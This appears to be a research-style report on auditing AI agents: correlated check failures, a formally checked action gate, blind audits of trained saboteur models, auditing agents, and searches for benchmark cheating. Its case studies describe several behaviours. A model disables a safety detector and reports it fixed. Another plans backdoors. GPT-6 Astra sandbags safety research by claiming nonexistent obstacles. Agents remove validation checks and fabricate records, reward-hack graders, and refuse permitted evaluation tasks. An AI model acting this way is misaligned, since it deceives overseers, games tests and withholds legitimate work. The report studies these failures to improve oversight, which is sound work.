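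Another reason short tests are a poor guide to long deployments is that an agent's nine-hundredth action may depend on hundreds of earlier results that no short test reproduces. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

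### Combining verified parts

Suppose the company proves that its email code never sends an attachment without an approval on record, and that the approval server records every decision correctly. The agent could still use its code interpreter to send an unapproved document directly to an outside server, even though both parts work as specified. Proofs about the parts prove that the whole system meets its specification only if someone also shows that the parts' specifications together imply the system's specification.

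Auditors rarely examine how the parts of an AI system work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for such audits and found 58. Nearly two thirds of these proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also cite an earlier count in which 57.3 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent the full system. Their searches ended in November 2024, so they missed most of the recent work on agents.

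Davis and colleagues draw a comparison with aerospace, where auditors must test for a fault at the level where it can occur, so a system-level fault requires a system-level test. Typical system-level faults include components that hand over to each other in the wrong order, a new component that uses up another's safety margin, and a warning that never reaches the person who needs it. They open with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, and name integration failures as primary contributors. For example, an update to how the control software fitted into the aircraft went out without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering the resulting errors.

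One approach for AI agents is to prove properties of a small component that every action must pass through. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent platform in which a component called the control ring decides whether to allow each action. It issues a single-use token for each action it allows, and the parts that carry out actions require a matching token. Soni built a simplified model of this logic with 291 reachable states and used a program to check every one. In none of them could an action happen without a token, a token be used twice, or an action happen after an order to stop.

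Soni also tested the checking program on three deliberately broken versions of the model, one for each property. The program found each fault and returned the shortest sequence of steps leading to it, which was four steps for an action without a token, five for a reused token and eight for an action after a stop order. This is good evidence that the program can detect faults of these kinds. To connect the model to the real software, the tests replay records of the software's actions and fail if the model does not permit them.

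The control ring bases its decisions partly on a risk score from a learned component, which is outside the model. If that component gives a harmful action a low score, the ring may issue a valid token and let the action go ahead, and all three properties would still hold. The proof shows that nothing bypasses the ring, but it does not cover how often the ring makes a bad decision. Soni states this limit and adds that the checks are exhaustive only for a small model and that every result comes from the project's own tests.

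Evidence about the ring's decisions has to come from testing. In one test, the platform blocked all 432 attacks that hid instructions in material for the agent to read. If those were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the rule of three would put the attacks' success rate below about 0.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. But attackers can keep trying until they find an attack that works and then use only that one, so *d* between the test attacks and the real ones could be close to 1.

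Later versions of the platform added memory, parallel agents and self-improvement. Soni reran the original check at each release and checked most of the new parts exhaustively in separate models of 8 to 273 states. If a fault arises only when two parts interact, such as the memory and the parallel agents, it would not appear in a model of just one of them.

The union bound can combine proofs and tests once someone has made a complete list of the ways the system could fail. If the proof rules out one way and samples limit two others to 1.0 and 0.5 percent, the total failure rate is at most 1.5 percent. As in the email audit, each sampled limit needs 97.5 percent confidence for the total to have 95 percent. The direct upload from the code interpreter is the kind of item that people leave off the list.

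### Checks that miss the same violations

An audit with two checks looks much stronger if their mistakes are independent. If a judge model misses 30 percent of violations and a human reader misses 20 percent, only 6 percent would get past both. Without independence, as many as 20 percent could.

Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment in which students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed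 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

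The causes were mostly subtle mistakes that several people had made separately. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, or if the angle at an end point is 0, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Because of this mistake, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If the failures had been independent, the chance of even one shared failure in a million tests would have been less than 1 percent.

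About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so different backgrounds didn't prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson write that the result may not extend to other programs. They concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently can overstate reliability, not that extra versions are useless. The paper was controversial, and they later answered its critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The issue is current again because language models have made extra versions easy to write,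 as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

The same reasoning about two programs plausibly applies to a person and a judge model who read the same transcript. Both depend on what the transcript contains, and both will find some violations harder to see than others. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 violations, the agent forged an approval so well that nobody could tell from the transcript. The judge misses those 200 and 100 of the others, while the reader misses only those 200. Their miss rates are 30 and 20 percent, as before, but they both miss 200 violations rather than the 60 expected if their misses were independent.

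The company would have trouble discovering this. If it tests the reader on the 700 violations that the judge caught, the reader finds them all and appears perfect. But the reader finds only 100 of the 300 violations that the judge passed. At that rate, the clean sample of 300 passes in the email audit would support a bound of about 345 hidden violations instead of 115, and the overall bound would rise from 3.0 to 5.3 percent.

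Adding a third reader would not help with the forged approvals. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers work out what could make several parts fail together and change the design to prevent this, rather than relying on chance to make backups fail differently. In the email audit, that would mean giving the second check different evidence, such as the approval server's log, which the agent can't edit. The two checks could still share a weakness, for instance if both rely on the same ambiguous rule about corrected documents.

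### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below any in the email audit. Aviation requirements for life-critical systems have been as strict as one failure in a billion missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about three billion missions without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of operation at one hour per mission.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that such requirements often lie at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve and, more often still, of what they can demonstrate. A simple calculation shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose an auditor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

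(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 are clean is about 50 percent, and the chance that the next 10,000 are clean is about 9 percent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a much longer series of runs will be clean, unless the auditor has other reasons to expect a low failure rate.

Combining versions of a program reduces the testing needed if we can assume that they fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would then fail together once in 100 million, and 30,000 clean runs are enough to bound each one separately. But in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted. Confirming that joint failures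 are that rare would take about 300 million clean runs, as many as testing the combined system directly.

Besides test results, engineers can use what they know about how a system was designed and how similar ones have performed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that expert judgement will remain important and study how to draw cautious conclusions from it. These conclusions can be much weaker than what the expert believes. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure on the next use could be just over 1 percent. The expert's 1 percent doubt adds about a thousand times as much to that figure as the once-in-100,000 failure rate does.

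*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also recognises that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. These positions are compatible because testing can reveal that a system is much worse than required, even if it can't show that the system is good enough.

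AI systems have an advantage over aircraft because a developer can run millions of copies of an agent in simulation. But if a model judges those runs, its mistakes limit how low a failure rate the test can establish. The agent may also recognise a simulation more easily at that scale. A developer can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to vary tasks and settings until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. This is targeted review on a large scale, so it gives developers failures to fix but doesn't estimate how often those failures occur.

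Designers can also reduce the need for a very low failure rate by making failures less harmful. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs run side by side. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely with backup procedures. The email agent could similarly hold any message on which two checks disagree until a person reviews it. The company would then only need to bound how often both checks pass the same bad email.

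## Experiments that test combined audits with known faults

If the judge model and the human readers in the email audit miss the same violation, the company can't discover this from its own results. It can measure such misses by planting violations and counting how many the audit finds. Suppose a colleague edits 60 clean transcripts so that the agent sends an unapproved document in each, then mixes them in with the rest without telling the reviewers. If the audit catches 45, it misses about a quarter of violations of this kind, and the 95 percent interval for the share caught is roughly 62 to 85 percent. The company could measure false alarms in the same way by planting harmless transcripts that look suspicious.

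Counting the known faults that a combined audit catches tests the judge's scores, the rule for choosing what people read, and the readers together. Any mistakes they share affect the count, so there is no need to assume that their errors are independent.

Researchers do the same with whole models by training one to misbehave in a known way, then asking auditors who haven't been told what is wrong with it to investigate. In 2025, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, according to Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. A person can audit each model this way only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic also tests AI agents as auditors because an agent can restart from the same state many times.

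### A blind audit of five models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model that was sabotaging the company's own work.

They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. To make the training examples, they instructed the model to sabotage any work for Anthropic and to plan in a private scratchpad first. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained a copy of the model on what remained, so that it learned to sabotage work without being instructed to. One saboteur learned from examples of drastic sabotage, such as deleting test data under the pretext of tidying up. The other two learned from examples meant to be subtle, though some were blatant. They also trained one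 of these two on invented documents about why Claude had turned against the company.

Treutlein and colleagues call the three saboteurs overt because none of them learned to hide from auditors. None misbehaved all the time, and on coding tasks from ordinary users, the two subtler ones committed clear sabotage in less than 1 percent of responses. The audit also included two benign models: the starting model, and a copy trained only on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

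The automated part of the audit used Petri, a tool described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). Researchers begin by writing *seed instructions*, short descriptions of situations to try. In one, an AI financial adviser discovers that an update tomorrow will make it favour risky investments. An auditor agent, itself a language model, then simulates each situation. It plays the user, invents tools for the target model and makes up the tools' replies. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another, or write the first words of the target's answer to see how the target continues.

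A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and self-preservation. The public version scores 36 qualities by default. The judge bases its summary on quotations it first extracts from the transcript, which Anthropic found substantially reduces invented details. People sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones.

Treutlein and colleagues used the settings of a real release audit, with about 700 seed instructions and about 2,100 transcripts. Co-author Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours in total, or an average of 24 minutes per model, to label each of the five models as a saboteur or benign.

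The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only the drastic saboteur. Bowman identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

Bowman found most of the evidence by reading transcripts with high scores for concerning behaviour. In one, a program for detecting dangerous AI outputs kept running out of memory, and the model was asked to repair it. The model changed the program so that it no longer searched for anything, then reported that it was fixed. In another, an employee pressed the model to release a different AI system without authorisation. The model correctly refused, but in its reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and asked whether the request was a test. An auditor who looked only at the model's actions would have passed that run.

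### How averaging hid two saboteurs

The judge model almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when the automated auditor combined thousands of transcripts into one result. Many of the other transcripts, including those of the benign models, showed more general erratic misbehaviour.

A few bad transcripts can have little effect on an average. Suppose an audit scores 2,100 transcripts of one model from 1 to 10, and the average is 2. A saboteur behaves identically except in ten transcripts, which score 9 instead of 2, so its average is 2.03. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the averages of two identical models would typically differ by about 0.05 by chance, so nobody could pick out the saboteur from the averages. But if its transcripts were sorted by score, the ten bad ones would be at or near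 the top.

The written report also omitted the evidence, because the agent did not include the incriminating examples from the transcript summaries in the overall summary. So a report can be misleading even if it contains no averages.

An average is also the wrong figure for Bowman's question, because one clear example can establish that a model commits sabotage, just as one refuted region is enough to fail a network in formal verification. Listing the highest-scoring transcripts, or counting those above a threshold, would probably have preserved the evidence. The report would need more than one kind of score, since Bowman found many of the examples by looking for "bizarre" behaviour rather than sabotage.

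Petri's averages are also hard to interpret because they depend on which situations the researchers chose, and many seeds don't try to provoke the behaviour in question. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing models with one another instead of reading the scores as absolute rates. In this experiment, the saboteurs were compared with two unusually erratic benign models. Treutlein and colleagues write that if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, auditors could have identified all three saboteurs from the scores alone. But the benign models also scored much worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who compared all five models with it would have had reason to suspect all of them.

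The experiment included only three saboteurs. If the audit catches each one independently with probability *c*, it catches all three with probability *c*³, which is 5 percent when *c* is about 37 percent. Three successes out of three therefore can't rule out an audit that misses more than half of such saboteurs. The explicit evidence that Bowman found makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't show how often the audit would succeed with other saboteurs or other auditors. Bowman also knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, which an auditor of an ordinary release has less reason to expect.

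The saboteurs sometimes sabotaged coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the audit more chances to catch them. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When prompted with "The next time I'm deployed," outside the normal chat format, one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

A saboteur that recognised the audit could also behave well until it was over. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make the simulations more realistic. A classifier makes the auditor agent rewrite implausible messages, and the seeds contain more detail. Together these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. They also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less prominent, and some models missed them. A clean transcript may therefore mean only that the model never noticed an opportunity to misbehave.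 Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and a newer version can place the target inside the software that would surround it in real use.

### How often automated auditors succeed

Agents can repeat an audit many times, so researchers can estimate how often the agents succeed. Anthropic's 2025 study tested three kinds of auditing agent on models with planted behaviours.

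The first agent investigated the same model that the four human teams had studied. It could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Working alone, it found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. It often failed because it settled on an early theory and stopped looking for others. When many copies worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the rates may be too high.

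The second agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. According to VentureBeat, the researchers planted these behaviours by instructing the models, and the agent had trouble with subtle ones such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research.

The third agent searched broadly, holding hundreds of conversations at once with no particular behaviour in mind. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours (95 percent interval about 35 to 93 percent). It produced many possibly concerning transcripts, which a person had to review. The score therefore measures only the search, and a complete audit would find fewer behaviours if the reviewer overlooked some of the relevant transcripts.

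A larger experiment found that an audit's success depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

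With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool used a second language model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. This raised the rate to 58 percent overall, and to more than 80 percent for the models trained on documents. The gains were modest for the models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared for those with the stronger training against confession. Testing only on the document-trained models would have made the agent look far more reliable.

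Adding evidence sometimes made the agent worse. When it could also read summaries of Petri's transcripts, its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. It became much better at finding models that defer too readily to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding models with a planted concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). Running both versions might therefore uncover more faults than running either alone. OpenAI also cautions that auditing agents' results depend on their access and resources, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

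Each of AuditBench's models has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. If an agent makes ten guesses about a model without one, all ten will be wrong, and in a real audit people would have to spend time rejecting them.

### Forty-six faults in three programs

An AI agent that writes software often writes the tests for it too. In their October study *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) used planted faults to find out what such tests miss and whether a separate verifier finds more.

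The study used three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Each had a written specification and a correct reference version. The researchers planted 46 faults, each made by a single local change to a reference version. Every faulty version passed a basic set of tests but failed a hidden, more thorough set. To avoid choosing only faults that suited their argument, the researchers had two outside models write two of the services, including their faults.

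Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. A fresh copy of the same model, which could not see the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote more tests in two stages, first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. Sion and April also tried each stage separately, and repeated the two-stage version with GPT-5.5, a model from another company. They ran everything five times for each service, 15 runs in all.

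| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after the tests were repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Fresh copy, specification only | 90.6% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Fresh copy, specification and code | 93.7% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Fresh copy, both stages | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

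The fresh copy detected more faults than the builder's tests. The two had the same detection rate for 34 of the 46 faults. Of the other 12, the fresh copy did better on 11 and the builder's tests on one. If each had been equally likely to do better on a given fault, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6 percent of the time. Sion and April preregistered two hypotheses, and the *p*-value for this one was 0.006 after correction for testing both.

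The additional detections came from behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, the payment service used a key to stop a repeated request from charging a customer twice. The key had to be tied to the user so that it still worked after the user logged out and back in. The builder got this right in every run. But when a planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, all the builder's tests still passed, as they would have if a later change had introduced the same fault.

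The difference varied across services. On the loans service, the builder and all three versions of the fresh copy detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run and missed the other one. Knight and Leveson found the same kind of shared miss among human programmers, and here a new reader of the same specification did not catch the fault either.

GPT-5.5, the model from another company, didn't help either. It did worse than the fresh Claude copy on 13 faults and better on none. This shows that a verifier's independence can't make up for weak tests. A verifier from a different provider could still be useful, since the study compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task.

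Sion and April also planted ambiguities in the specifications. They left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty key is valid. The fresh copy raised that question in three of five runs when it had only the specification, and in all five when it worked in two stages. The builder and the version that saw the code from the start never raised it. Asking a verifier to read the specification before the code may therefore help reveal cases left undecided by an unclear rule.

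The false alarms were a larger problem than the missed faults. Every program the builder produced was correct, so every blocked release was a mistake. Most of the blocks came from a defect in the researchers' software, which ran certain tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests first counted as invalid. The builder had pointed out the problem when it rejected one set of failures, and the researchers found the defect after the runs had finished.

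Once the affected tests ran properly, the two-stage verifier still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, although only 0.7 percent of its tests were wrong. One failed test was enough to block a program, so even rare errors could block many correct programs. At that rate, with 100 tests and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong test would be about 50 percent. A person would need to examine the failed tests before treating the result as a violation.

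### Testing the auditor itself

The defective test software shows that the parts of an audit need testing too. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes programs to check AI agents' work. To judge these programs, they needed trustworthy verdicts for comparison, so they first tested the official checks of several benchmarks on solutions whose correctness they knew.

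The τ²-bench benchmark contains customer service tasks with reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues removed one step from a solution or slightly changed one value to produce near-misses that the benchmark's official check should fail. They also added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, to produce variants that it should pass. The check got every case right for 89 of 146 tasks. For 33, it accepted at least one near-miss, and on those tasks it rejected only 53 percent of near-misses on average. For 23 of the remaining 24, an agent that did nothing got full marks.

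Planted faults need checking as well, because a change intended as damage may be harmless. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues cut short or corrupted correct work in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. When they examined the 44 by hand, they found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. If the 89 rejected results were all faulty, the tests missed 10 of 99 faults, or about 10 percent, compared with 33 percent if all 133 changes are counted as faults.

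They also used a language model agent to audit official checks by reading their code and reporting suspected defects. To test this auditor, they gave it one check written to be correct and another with a planted defect. It reported nothing for the first and found the defect in the second. These two tests are a sensible minimum, because they would have exposed an auditor that always or never reports defects. But one success is weak evidence about the detection rate, since an auditor that finds only one defect in 20 would still pass the second test 5 percent of the time.

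Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a defect the auditor reported as confirmed only after they had written a solution that exploited it, run the real check on that solution and obtained the predicted score. They also required the reference solution to get full marks first. In one confirmed case, a check for a data-processing task compared five totals but ignored which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

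For the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the auditor reported 723 suspected defects in the checks for 82 tasks. A second agent then tried to refute them, with instructions to reject a finding if in any doubt, and rejected all but 158. Zhang and colleagues ran solutions for 70 findings, confirming 36 and refuting 2. One run failed, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks.

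The 36 confirmed findings affected 27 tasks, or 33 percent. If the unconfirmed findings that survived refutation are all correct too, the number rises to 62 tasks, or 76 percent. The lower figure is well supported because someone can rerun each example. The true number could exceed 62, since the auditor may have missed defects in the other 20 tasks.

### Why natural faults may be harder to find

An audit's success rate with planted faults applies to natural ones only if both are about equally easy to find. The email audit's upper limit of 115 hidden violations assumed that readers catch every violation they read. If readers caught 90 percent of planted violations, the company might raise the limit to 128, but if they notice only half of the natural ones, the correct limit is 230. Planting more violations would not reveal the error, because those would also be easier to find than the natural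 ones.

People can only plant faults they have thought of. If nobody at the company imagines that the agent could forge an approval, no planted transcript will contain a forged one. Planting can also leave traces. Treutlein and colleagues warn that their training method may have caused some of their saboteurs' admissions, which might not occur in a model that became a saboteur another way. They add that the audit probably didn't depend on these admissions, because Bowman also found open sabotage by all three models.

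Anthropic's audits have since missed natural faults. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic also tried to trace the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown in one incident, but could not identify a single root cause. Researchers who plant a fault know its cause, so they have a better idea of where to look for the fault.

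OpenAI's report, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes another natural fault, this one in the company's GPT-6 Astra. Researchers noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave it matched tasks that differed only in their descriptions. It completed about 10 percent of the required items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as AI capabilities work. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said there was no evidence that this was strategic. The model may have found the tasks suspicious and been reluctant to refuse openly.

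An audit needs to examine both individual transcripts and averages. In the saboteur audit, individual transcripts contained evidence that did not show in the averages. With GPT-6 Astra, a single weak piece of work could have been an honest failure, and comparing averages revealed the pattern. Auditors find deliberate underperformance hard to recognise even when researchers have planted it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors could not consistently tell it from genuine inability by questioning the model or by simple inspection of its internals. Further training reliably restored the hidden ability, but it also improved models that had been doing their best, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that those models had underperformed deliberately.

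Researchers can make test faults more natural by recreating the conditions that might produce them instead of choosing the behaviour directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, "Hacker Opus", often cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the normal model on alignment tests without a grader. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it also misbehaved in situations where it had previously refused. An audit that never included a visible grader would probably have missed this misbehaviour.

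Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that auditing games do not strongly support companies' claims that their tests would catch misalignment. Its example is Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview probably has no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. Failures in these games are easier to interpret than successes. If an audit misses a model that sabotages openly, there is little reason to trust it with one that hides its sabotage, which may evade even an audit that catches open sabotage.

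## How public and independent evaluators review agent transcripts

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain a fault. Organisations that test new models, including AISI in Britain, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the nonprofit METR, produce thousands of transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. All three search transcripts with automated checks and have people read some of them. Such a review can easily show that a problem exists. Its ability to show how common the problem is depends mainly on whether anyone read a random sample of the transcripts that the check did not flag.

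### From improvised reading to a pipeline

AISI described an early review in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). It had run nine models ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, which gave 6,390 transcripts. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string called a flag. Staff first read some failed runs from ten of the tasks and noticed that some models refused to take part, while others gave up partway. They then searched all the transcripts for signs of these behaviours, such as transcript length, tool use and stock phrases.

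About 30 percent of the transcripts from one model, which AISI calls B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95 percent of B4's messages in those were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether B4 was able to solve those tasks. A keyword search for a similar phrase also matched 30 percent of B4's transcripts. These counts covered every transcript rather than a sample, though a keyword search misses refusals that are worded differently.

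For subtler behaviour, AISI had GPT-4.1 read a small subset of the transcripts message by message. Checking ten failed runs from each model for one behaviour cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100 per behaviour. Staff spot-checked both positive and negative results but did not draw a random audit sample. AISI acknowledges this gap and suggests a better protocol would include a sampling procedure that bounds how common a feature is.

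The guide by Dubois and colleagues sets out seven steps for reviewing transcripts. CAISI and METR were among the organisations involved, and CAISI contributed lessons from its own reviews. The first two steps are to state the purpose of the analysis and to put the transcripts into a searchable database. Evaluators may remove incomplete runs at this point, but they should still report how many there were.

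In the third step, people read transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some at random or looking for:

- passes and fails, very high and very low scores, and runs that only just passed or failed
- tasks on which repeated attempts got very different scores, or on which the evaluators expected the model to succeed
- runs that ended at a time or message limit, or that contain tool errors
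- successes after suspiciously few steps
- models that solved a hard task but failed an easier one
- transcripts of different lengths
- rare but important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, which reviewers should read at a higher rate than their share of the set

Reviewers can cover more material by reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or a few turns before and after an interesting moment. Most of these criteria make the review targeted, but oversampling a rare category can still support an estimate if reviewers choose at random within it.

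In the fourth step, evaluators narrow the question to something a check can detect, and in the fifth they build the check, which the guide calls a scanner. In the sixth, people label a set of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's output, and evaluators compare the labels with that output. In the last step, evaluators use the results either to act on individual runs or to analyse patterns statistically.

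Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with models that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. Reading the transcripts suggested that the models were refusing, but a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some clear refusals. They then had a judge model sort transcripts into four grades of refusal. At first the judge sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its instructions. On 400 labelled runs, it chose the right grade 99 percent of the time.

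While checking these results, they noticed that some agents abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable. They widened the definition of refusal to include this and checked the judge against the same labelled set again. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends validating the final version of the judge on transcripts not used to refine it.

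Kirgis and colleagues also argue that the purpose of a review determines how much proof it needs. If evaluators want to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed incidents are enough. The check should be designed to miss as few incidents as possible, since people can quickly discard false alarms. A claim about what causes success or failure needs more care, because false alarms and missed cases can both bias it.

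### CAISI's search for cheating

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search for cheating in the centre's old transcripts. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement.

CAISI explains the method in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three judge models received each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat, the run's score and information about the intended solution. They gave each suspected instance of cheating a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported those with an average score of at least 5. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

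| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

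Some of these rates are based on only a few cases. On Cybench, CAISI confirmed four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code twice, and o4-mini was the only model to pass the tests improperly, which it did five times. Each model attempted 498 tasks, so o4-mini's rate was 1 percent, five times the combined rate.

CAISI states its rates as lower bounds because human confirmation removes false alarms but can't add cheating that the judges missed. The cut-off causes some of these misses. If one judge gives a 10 and the other two give a 1, the average is 4 and the case goes unreported. CAISI had good reason to accept such misses, because it found that averaging reduced the effect of occasional mistakes by a single judge.

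Reading transcripts at random would have been a poor way to find these cases. CAISI warns in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a random sample of 100 transcripts would contain no cheating 74 percent of the time. Cheating is sometimes much more common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. At that rate, a random sample of three transcripts would almost certainly include an attempt to cheat.

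CAISI advises starting with overzealous judges, such as ones that report every internet search, and then using human review to narrow the criteria. Cases where the judges disagree help identify unclear rules. Giving the judges the intended solutions made them much more reliable, because flags can be hidden in so many ways that a legitimate solution may look like a trick.

Some of the confusion came from the rules. CAISI had never told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up any additional information, even though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. Clearer rules reduced the judges' false alarms.

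The rates in the table also exclude failed attempts, which were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

### A much higher rate on the same benchmark

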